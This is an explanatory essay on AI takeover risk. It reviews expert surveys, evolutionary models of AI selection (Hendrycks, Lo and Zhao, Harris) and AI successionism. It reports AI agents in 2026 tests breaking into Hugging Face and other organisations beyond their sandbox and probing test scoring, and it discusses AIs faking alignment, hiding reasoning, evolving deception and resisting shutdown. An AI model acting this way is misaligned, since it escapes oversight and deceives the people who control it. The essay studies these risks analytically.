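The time frame, a few thousand years, is also unusual. Some researchers think today's methods will run short of human-written training data, or that AI needs a fundamentally new design before it can plan well. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems matter more over decades than over millennia. They also argue that AI need not be superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of systems about as capable as humans might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

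Almost any safeguard looks unreliable over thousands of years. If the chance of a fatal alignment failure is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for a century, but only a 5% chance of avoiding one for 3,000 years. Alignment could therefore be likely to fail eventually, even if everyone alive today is fairly safe. The yearly chance might also fall as people learn from early mistakes. A danger spread over millennia is a weak reason to hold back from adopting AI this decade, unless what people do this decade determines the later odds.

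Widespread use of AI might make it easier for AI systems to take control, because they would be harder to ban. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, note that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder it becomes to get rid of. No single firm has a reason to take this into account. They also doubt that mass unemployment would lead to a lasting ban, because labour unrest has usually only delayed automation. They give one exception, New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

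One of the critics, Rory Svarc, objects that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction. Countries often want different things, and a state that seeks power may still care somewhat about people elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues reply that fear of retaliation helps keep the peace between countries, and that humans may be unable to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. Their reply also weakens Bales's comparison with trade. They add that people might constantly replace AI systems and frustrate their goals, and that such hostile conditions would make a desire for self-preservation more dangerous. They think alignment has a substantial chance of failing, but they don't claim it is hopeless.

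In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung questions whether the list is complete. For instance, there might be many superhuman AI systems, with the well-aligned ones restraining the others. A missing route makes the risk look greater than it is. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far above the true risk. They compare it to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party. If he does skip it, the reason will probably be on the list. But people know far more about friends and parties than about living alongside superhuman AI, which nobody has experienced.

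### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject the view of AI as something like a rival species and compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world.

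Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI takes effect slowly. A new method has little effect until companies build products with it and people change how they work, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic shows why people are cautious. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, which happens only after the doctor suspects it.

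Adoption is also slow in less dangerous areas. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

Slow change leaves time for ordinary methods of control. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules curbed such trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. To guard against catastrophes, they recommend resilience, the ability of societies to withstand and recover from harm, and they put a high priority on reducing uncertainty. They think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal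 technology. For example, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Noema* that restricting the open release of models makes sense if the aim is to prevent an autonomous AI beyond human control, but could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies.

If this view is right, most adoption can go ahead under ordinary regulation. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% can agree with them about the median. Adoption is also slow partly because regulators and hospitals are careful, so its slowness is no reason for them to be less careful. And Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risks mainly in deployment, whereas an AI company can use a new model extensively before releasing it. Anthropic already uses its own models to speed up its research.

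### Do nearer harms deserve the attention?

Richards and colleagues also point out that species have wiped out others by competing with them for resources, by hunting or over-consuming them, or by altering their environment, and that superior intelligence wasn't the deciding factor. The spread of plants, for example, is thought to have contributed to a mass extinction in the Late Devonian that killed three quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues think none of these mechanisms applies to AI today, because AI relies on people for its energy, chips and cables, and a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve what it relied on. AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all fully automated, and humans could intervene at each major step towards that.

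Butler made much the same point when he said machines would treat humans well because they needed them. But the checkpoints are themselves steps in adopting AI, and they help only if someone assesses the risk at each one. Every automated mine or port slightly reduces the dependence that protects us, and the company automating it will be thinking about its own costs.

Others doubt that software could overcome the physical obstacles to killing 8.3 billion people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system might trick a human into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that such projects would more likely fail than succeed; otherwise, drug design would be easy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute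 objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take catastrophic risk seriously, agree that extinction needs a separate explanation, because people live in so many places and circumstances that even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors. These are good objections to confident predictions of extinction, but AI systems could take control without killing everyone.

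Articles in *Noema* and from Brookings both conclude that governments and researchers should focus mostly on more urgent harms. Richards and colleagues list surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among these harms. They compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the probability is minute, but not to someone who thinks it is one in ten, because at those odds even a large finite loss would be worth a lot of effort to prevent.

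Fear of a takeover hasn't obviously crowded out other concerns about AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers centralised control the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

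Brookings based its priorities partly on its view in July 2025 that superintelligence was remote. It saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That claim looks much weaker now, given how much METR found AI contributing to Anthropic's research by autumn 2026. Brookings' claim that recent gains were concentrated in areas with clear right answers is better supported, since METR's tests suggest that AI is still weak at judgment.

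### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The researchers running the test didn't know it was happening, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr carried in September. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be working in isolation. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

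Anthropic made a similar disclosure at the end of July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured, the earliest in April.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of the takeover argument. Nobody had told the agents to attack that company, but doing so was useful for their task, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Hundreds of them also cooperated. Bales had noted that AI systems would probably need to coordinate to seize power, and it was uncertain whether they could. Brookings' assurance that AI models do nothing "unless they are told to by humans" now needs qualifying, because people may set a task without choosing or foreseeing how the AI will carry it out.

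But we can learn little from this evidence about whether AI agents have broad goals, such as seizing power. If METR is right about the motive, the agents wanted something narrow, like a student who breaks into a school to find out how an exam is marked, and the test itself gave them the reason to want it. They were also in a hacking exercise, which tested their ability to break into things. People found out and contained them.

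Sceptics also have to explain the attack. It happened inside a developer's own testing programme, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on gave no protection. Their advice about resilience seems sounder, since the damage would have been worse if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack. The attack is also consistent with the expectation of Richards and colleagues that flawed AI, short of superintelligence, would do serious harm.

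Some researchers have become much more worried. In 2019, Paul Christiano described a slow decline of human influence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with catastrophic results. Break-ins by agents in a test are a reason to take that risk seriously, but they can't show that AI systems could keep power once people tried to take it back.

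### What expert estimates are worth

The best-known survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

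AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, leaving 1,580 people after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median estimate rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

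Two smaller surveys are more recent. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance at 60% to 80%, while others thought it was low or said too little was known to give a number. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026 but did not ask for a probability of extinction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but that 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

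The question in the AI Impacts survey covered permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction, and it set no deadline. Some people leave this out when they quote the result. On TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports a much stronger claim by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

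The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2098. The two outcomes sound almost the same, and the researchers couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. Wording presumably affects guesses about extinction as well.

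Estimates also depend on who is asked. Among people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median estimate beforehand was around 50%. The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on. Researchers also have no past AI takeovers to learn from, and being good at building models may not make them good at forecasting what societies will do with those models. The newest large survey was also done a year and a half before the break-ins.

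These numbers show that the concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, but they don't establish whether the real chance is 1% or 30%. That difference matters greatly in deciding how much adoption is worth giving up. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

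## Would competition among AI systems favour those that help humans?

The usual takeover argument concerns how training can miss what developers intend. But developers aren't the only people who decide which AI systems spread. Customers keep some and drop others, rivals imitate whatever sells, and new models build on old ones. Over many rounds, AI systems could come to behave in ways no developer chose. Butler thought machines would treat humans kindly because they needed us, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects evolution to work against such kindness.

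### Evolution without a wish to reproduce

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. It doesn't require genes or any intention to reproduce. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and in 2022 Microsoft gave it up in favour of one that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design had thus spread to a rival company.

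AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, since companies adapt models to different tasks, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agents never to break the law and another that tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. Agents with the looser instruction have more options, so they will generally do better, and other companies will copy them. A system that is awkward to switch off will also tend to stay in use longer, even if nobody designed it that way.

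He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, using the word for any behaviour that helps a system spread to the detriment of others. AI that takes over a clerk's job can therefore be selfish even if it serves its owner perfectly, and many systems that are selfish in this sense would not be hostile.

Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to humans and AI. Animals help others that can return the favour, but AI systems will gain little from our favours once they are far more capable than we are. People rarely cooperate with ravens for the same reason. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to us. Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems would gain nothing by including humans who contributed nothing.

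None of these arguments uses a formal model. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and asked why Hendrycks jumped to such extreme conclusions without one. Lo and Zhao, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, have since built such a model, in a draft dated November 2026. It gives some support to both Butler and Hendrycks.

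### Helping humans as insurance

The individuals in Lo and Zhao's model are "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power running AI. A lineage is all the instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

In each generation, an instance either spends part of its resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call the aligned action, or spends all of them on producing more instances, which they call the self-directed action. "Aligned" here describes only what a system does, whatever its goals.

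Suppose one AI lineage spends resources on public health, and people become richer and buy more AI from every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. The helpful lineage has spent resources that its competitors kept, so it grows more slowly than they do and its share of the population shrinks. Competition therefore doesn't favour helping when all lineages share the benefits, however large those benefits are.

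Helping people can benefit an AI lineage if people return the help selectively. Occasionally, a failure affects every instance of a lineage at once, such as a fault in their shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the loss of their energy supply. The lineage then depends on someone to restore it. If people prefer to restore instances that have helped them, helping works like insurance, because it is a small disadvantage in normal times but makes restoration more likely after a disaster.

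A lineage does best by insuring only partly. Imagine 50 generations with one shared failure. Helping costs an instance 10% of its resources, people restore only aligned instances, and the lineage can't restore itself:

- A lineage that never helps dies out at the failure.
- A lineage whose instances all help survives intact, but it has lost a tenth of its growth 49 times over. It ends up at 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%, of the size it would have reached without the cost or the failure.
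- A lineage in which a fifth of the instances help loses only 2% each time, which leaves 37%. The failure then cuts that to a fifth, or about 7%.

The mixed lineage ends up about 13 times as large as the one that always helps. The general calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *f* | Aligned share: the fraction of a lineage's instances that help humans |
| *p* | Chance of a shared failure in each AI generation |
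| *c* | Cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's resources |
| *s* | Targeting accuracy: people restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s* |
| *r* | 2*s* − 1, the difference between those two probabilities |
| *h*ₕ | Human restoration capacity: how many instances a restored instance contributes to the next generation |
| *h*ₐ | Autonomous restoration capacity: how many it contributes without human help |

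Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

*I*(*f*) = *p* log[(1 − *s*)*h*ₕ + *h*ₐ + *f r h*ₕ] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *fc*)]

where *m* is the number of instances that a self-directed instance pays for in a normal generation. If people provide only restoration, and *s* is above one half, the maximum is at

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*

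with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which rises as failures become more common and falls as helping becomes more expensive. The middle term is the protection that leaks to self-directed instances because people restore some of them by mistake. The last is the lineage's ability to rescue itself, which makes insurance less necessary.

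If a lineage has a 2% chance of failure per generation and helping humans carries a 10% penalty, selection favours 20% alignment, provided that people target restoration perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself. The favoured level of alignment falls to about 8% if people are right only 90% of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 86%. At 90% accuracy, it also falls to zero once the lineage's own restoration capacity exceeds about 6.3% of the human capacity, so a slight reduction in AI's dependence on humans would be enough to remove the incentive to help.

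Rewards in normal times are far more effective. Suppose people give the instances they judge to be aligned an extra payment worth a fraction *B* of normal resources. Selection then favours full alignment whenever *rB* is at least *c*. With a 10% cost, a payment of 12.5% is enough if people judge with 90% accuracy, but it would have to be 50% if their accuracy were 60%. This is encouraging because customers already pay for AI they find useful. But they pay for what helps them, so an agent that makes its owner money by breaking the law undetected earns a reward for the wrong behaviour.

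### How dependence wears away

Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which lineages could come to need people less, one of which is investing in self-repair. As soon as a unit of resources restores more through self-repair than through helping people, selection favours lineages that put all their protective resources into self-repair, and alignment drops to zero at once. This is Hendrycks's point about ravens in economic terms, except that it can happen while humans are still useful.

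Alignment can also decline without any technical progress. If people can restore only a limited number of instances after each failure, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. In the example with 90% accuracy, a lineage whose own capacity is 4% of the human capacity per instance would be about 3% aligned. If the AI population doubled, the ratio would reach 8% and alignment would disappear. Wider adoption could therefore weaken the incentive. But this depends on the kind of restoration, since one software patch can repair a million copies as easily as ten.

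### Some alignment may not be enough

A lineage that helps humans with a fifth of its activity may harm them with the rest. Lo and Zhao represent this with a simple equation:

human growth rate = *g* + *E*[*f*β₊ − (1 − *f*)β₋]

Here *g* is how fast the human population would grow without AI, β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the amount of AI per person. If exposure can rise without limit, *g* eventually makes no difference, and humans survive only if *f* is greater than β₋/(β₊ + β₋). When benefit and harm are equally strong, about half of all AI activity must be aligned.

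The 20% in the best case above is well short of that. Reaching 50% with perfect targeting and no rewards would require shared failures in 5% of generations instead of 2%, or a cost of helping of 4% instead of 10%. The requirement is lower if exposure has a ceiling, and no alignment is needed if human growth would stay positive even at that ceiling.

The decline to extinction also requires AI that can outgrow humans without their help. If AI lineages can't restore themselves at all and exposure is capped, the model partly supports Butler. As the human population shrinks, it restores fewer AI systems, so each failure does more damage to the AI population, and the harm to humans falls before they die out. Humans may still suffer a long decline before that happens.

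Where AI can restore itself but human help still matters, chance can decide the outcome. More people means more capacity to restore AI, which strengthens the incentive to help people, while fewer people weakens it. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of failures from a single starting point. In 52% of them, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations. Early AI failures may benefit people in the long run. In one of the two runs shown in detail, AI failed five times in the first human generation and humans prospered. In the other, it failed only once in that period, and humans declined because the AI population had grown too large before alignment could catch up.

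Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of assumptions from ranges they considered illustrative. With human restoration alone and no self-repair, 7.9% of the combinations gave some alignment, and only 2.4% gave enough for human survival. Adding a 20% reward in normal times raised the share giving enough for survival to 36.4%. With more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share, it reached 99.7% even without a reward. These percentages aren't probabilities of survival, because nobody has records of the right kind of failure to estimate *p*, but they do show that rescue is a much less reliable incentive than payment.

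### Would people keep rewarding the right systems?

Finding out which AI systems help takes time and money, but if it leads to better AI, everyone gets the same benefit, including people who leave the checking to others. In the model, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, so checkers die out. Targeting then becomes random, and alignment is lost. If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread to everyone once it passes a critical mass, but it still disappears if it starts below that level.

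This is hard to believe as a biological claim, because human generations last 25 to 30 years and there is no reason to think that a habit of vetting software is inherited. But free riding doesn't need inheritance. A company can quickly decide to stop auditing its suppliers because its competitors don't audit theirs. Governments deal with similar problems by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, and Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change their result.

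Governments could also penalise self-directed systems, for example by denying them computing power. A system can escape a penalty by helping people, by merely appearing to, or by spreading through channels that people don't control. In the following example, helping costs 10% of a system's growth, faking costs 15% and escaping costs 20%, while inspectors misjudge 10% of the systems that don't fake or escape. The numbers show how fast each type grows compared with a self-directed system that faces no penalty:

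| Share of growth that the penalty removes | Self-directed | Helps | Fakes | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helping wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty isn't worth avoiding. Under a harsher one, helpful systems that inspectors misjudge lose so much that faking becomes the better strategy. If inspectors made no mistakes, there would be no upper limit, provided that faking takes more resources than helping. If it takes fewer, no penalty works. Better inspection is therefore more valuable than harsher punishment. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment in which strong penalties for misbehaviour in models' written reasoning led the models to hide the misbehaviour.

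Penalties also require people who can manage without the AI they police. Lo and Zhao assume that this independence reduces reproduction and helps only when AI fails. If the reduction is 30% and such failures occur in 12% of human generations, selection favours a population that is 40% independent. If AI becomes more reliable and they occur in only 3% of generations, that share falls to 10%. More reliable AI may therefore leave fewer people able to restrain it. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment is similar.

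### After the controls end

According to Lo and Zhao, even if penalties made nearly all AI systems aligned, this would make no difference in the long run if people then lost or gave up control over which systems spread. The population of systems would move towards whatever level of alignment people's remaining rewards and rescues favoured.

They give the example of people who no longer distinguish between helpful and self-directed systems. If helping humans puts a system at a 5% disadvantage in each AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations to a human one, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its initial value in one human generation. A ratio that starts at 1,000 to 1 falls to 77 to 1 after one human generation and 6 to 1 after two. After three, aligned systems are in the minority.

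Someone who checked after the first of those generations would see 99% alignment and might conclude that the controls had been unnecessary. Lo and Zhao find similar delays in simulations where people keep rescuing helpful systems to some extent. The average aligned share was still at least 87% over the first human generation, although it was heading for 48%, 20% or 38%, depending on the conditions. It typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to those levels. At today's pace, that would take centuries, leaving plenty of time to notice the decline and respond.

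Selection also can't favour a type of system that doesn't exist. If no fully self-directed systems remain when control ends, the worst outcome is that selection favours the least aligned type left, unless people or AI systems create a less aligned one.

### Testing the assumptions

Lo and Zhao's partial insurance works only if a lineage's instances act independently, so that some help while others don't. That is doubtful for copies of one model, which share weights and will often respond in the same way. Lo and Zhao also analyse the opposite extreme, where all of a lineage's instances do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With a 2% chance of failure, a 10% cost and 90% accuracy, their formula gives no alignment, even if the lineage can't restore itself at all. With perfect accuracy, it gives full alignment, but only while autonomous capacity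 is below about 0.6% of human capacity.

The human side of the model is cruder. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed activity harms people, without deriving the harm from an account of work, land or energy. That is a strong assumption, because an instance depends partly on revenue, and customers generally pay for things they want. A self-directed system might serve its customers well and spend the proceeds on growth, as many companies do. It could still harm people by competing with them for land and energy, which is how absolute disempowerment would come about. But we can't use the model to estimate how much harm to expect, so the requirement that half of AI activity be aligned is only an illustration.

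The most basic objection is that people design AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they find his argument "not compelling as it stands". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) presents their point that even a ruthless market may not favour selfish traits when intelligent planners do the selecting. Dogs evolved too, but breeders chose which ones had puppies, and most dogs are friendlier than wolves.

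An equation that Hendrycks himself relies on, the Price equation, makes the disagreement clearer. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = effect of selection + average change from parent to offspring

Selection raises the average of any trait that goes with faster spread. Traits can also change between one generation and the next, through mutation in animals and by other means in AI, including deliberate redesign. Suppose half of all AI systems are honest, but dishonest ones spread 20% faster. Selection alone cuts the honest share to about 45% in one generation. If developers also make one in ten of the dishonest systems' successors honest, the share ends up at about 51%. So even if Hendrycks is right about the direction of selection, he may be wrong about where AI ends up.

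This helps only if developers can recognise dishonesty and are willing to give up a product that sells better. Hendrycks expects competition to wear down that willingness, and notes that even if some developers build unselfish systems, others can build selfish ones that outcompete them. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger, but only if the systems reproduced on their own without human supervision, in truly Darwinian competition. The two started from different positions, and Boudry writes in a forum post also called *The Selfish Machine* that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is.

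### When AI designs its successors

Evolution among AI systems that design their own successors falls between selective breeding and natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs. Each program proposes successors, which may look nothing like it, and humans decide how much computing power to give each one. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power it receives.

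Fitness doesn't necessarily rise in such a system. A line of programs could keep designing worse successors until it died out. A worse design could also be a step towards a much better one, so the success of a program's immediate successors matters less than the average growth of all its descendants over the long run.

Harris proves that the population converges on the highest fitness it can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, one that produces only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the best program so far, which keeps spreading even if later programs are worse.

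The fittest AI programs aren't necessarily the best for people. If the average benefit of a program varies smoothly with its fitness and stays within limits, the population converges on the benefit that goes with the highest fitness, which may not be the greatest benefit available. This convergence doesn't guarantee safety if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because a few bad programs may keep appearing even when nearly all are excellent.

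Harris's most worrying result is that evolution can select for deception as well as ability. This happens when people allocate computing power according to how useful they judge each program to be, and deceiving them adds to a program's score just as real ability does. A program with 8 points of ability and 3 of deception then beats an honest program with 10 points of ability. The human control over AI's reproduction that Boudry and Friederich count on therefore depends on how well people can judge AI.

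Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead, such as how well a program does at a well-defined computational task. That would remove the reward for flattering a human judge, but it would favour whatever the task measures. Christiano's police forces also had an objective measure, reported crime, which they lowered by suppressing complaints. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, so an automatic scorer can also be a target. Harris's programs don't communicate with one another or adjust their designs to how people behave, so they lack much of what made the Hugging Face agents hard to contain.

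## Would replacement be bad if the successors were better than us?

People who worry about replacement assume that it would be bad for humans to lose control of their future or die out. Some people disagree because they think AI systems could become better than we are, and that humanity may, or even should, make way for them. Moravec expressed a similar view in the 1980s, and it is now called "AI successionism".

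It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Vox calls the view highly influential. But people can attend without agreeing, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI could just be a tool for us. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) doubts that the view is common among the AI researchers she meets in San Francisco, although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place.

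### The case for giving way

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI will inevitably succeed us. He gave his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody runs the whole world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
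4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton allows that the successors could be AI-augmented humans. His four steps only predict what will happen, so he needs other reasons for welcoming it. One is that building an intelligent machine would be a triumph in people's effort, over thousands of years, to understand their own minds. Another is that AI continues the development of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which is now producing designed beings. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard these beings as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He also thinks humanity has a fairly bad record, which makes him more open to change.

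Patel accepts all four steps but isn't reassured. He points out that Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a generation of them. He also argues that unhappiness with the tsar wasn't a good enough reason for Russians to back whatever revolution came along.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who organises events on the "worthy successor", is more selective. He wants to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. An AI system that merely defeated us wouldn't qualify. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that Faggella believes we have a moral duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar but now questions whether being superior is a reason to take over.

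### Could a peaceful decline be acceptable?

In an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, Matthew Barnett made the more modest suggestion that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good if everyone's interests count equally. He points out that aristocrats lost power as industry grew, yet weren't necessarily worse off as individuals, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise prosper while AI systems gained most of the power. AI systems may also have interests that matter, and Barnett thinks we should let them pursue their own goals peacefully and lawfully, as we let children do when they grow up.

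Barnett expects humans to live off their property, as pensioners live off savings. Another reader objected that AI systems would invest better than humans and end up owning everything. Suppose humans own 90% of all capital and earn 5% a year on it, while AI systems own 10% and earn 10% a year. If both reinvest all their returns, AI systems will own half of all capital after about 47 years. After a century they will own 92%, but humans will be about 130 times as rich as at the start. Barnett could therefore be right about living standards even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about influence.

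The humans in this example stay rich only if AI systems respect their property. Barnett replies that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society, but the law still protects us. A sceptical reader answers that chimpanzees could never have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. The sceptic's argument is stronger. Laws against theft last partly because nearly everyone is vulnerable to theft and wants protection. AI systems might want such laws among themselves without needing to extend them to us.

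### Would AI minds be worth more than ours?

Many arguments for succession have roughly this form:

1. A life has value because of what its mind is like, whatever its species and whatever it is made of.
2. AI systems could have minds at least as valuable as ours, and perhaps much more valuable.
3. Preferring a future with humans to one with better minds is therefore a bias.
4. So humanity may, or should, give way.

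The first premise is attractive. If a being can suffer, it is hard to see why its suffering should matter less because it runs on silicon. Barnett thinks it makes more sense to draw a moral line between beings that can feel and beings that can't than between biological and digital beings. This would be a reason to count AI systems' interests alongside ours, but not to stop counting ours.

The second premise is much weaker, because nobody has good evidence that today's AI systems feel anything. They learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so they could describe feelings without having any. Sutton's four steps concern intelligence, and a highly intelligent system might have no experiences at all. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, the cosmologist Martin Rees says we should step aside provided that the successors are conscious. Some philosophers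 think that even unfeeling successors could have value as witnesses to what humans did, or because they might one day create conscious life. But that value would do little to make up for losing everyone who can enjoy anything.

Uncertainty about consciousness is a strong reason to wait. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth three times as much as a human one if its members were conscious and nothing if they weren't, with even odds of each. Replacing humanity now would be worth 1.5 human civilisations on average, which is better than keeping humanity forever. But if researchers could first find out whether the AI systems were conscious, and humanity gave way only if they were, the average would rise to 2, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Even someone with no special loyalty to humans should prefer to wait, unless the delay would wipe out the gain.

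Even if AI minds could be better than ours, the ones we actually get might not be. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, and Harris showed how it could favour deceptive ones. Competition doesn't have to produce bad minds, since natural selection produced humans, who are conscious and often kind. But human kindness evolved among animals that raised children and needed one another's help. If consciousness used computing power without making an AI system more successful, selection would tend to remove it.

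### Is it a bias to prefer humans?

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of being a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk's position may have changed since. In October 2026 he described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Teslo takes the remark to mean that Musk has come to accept succession.

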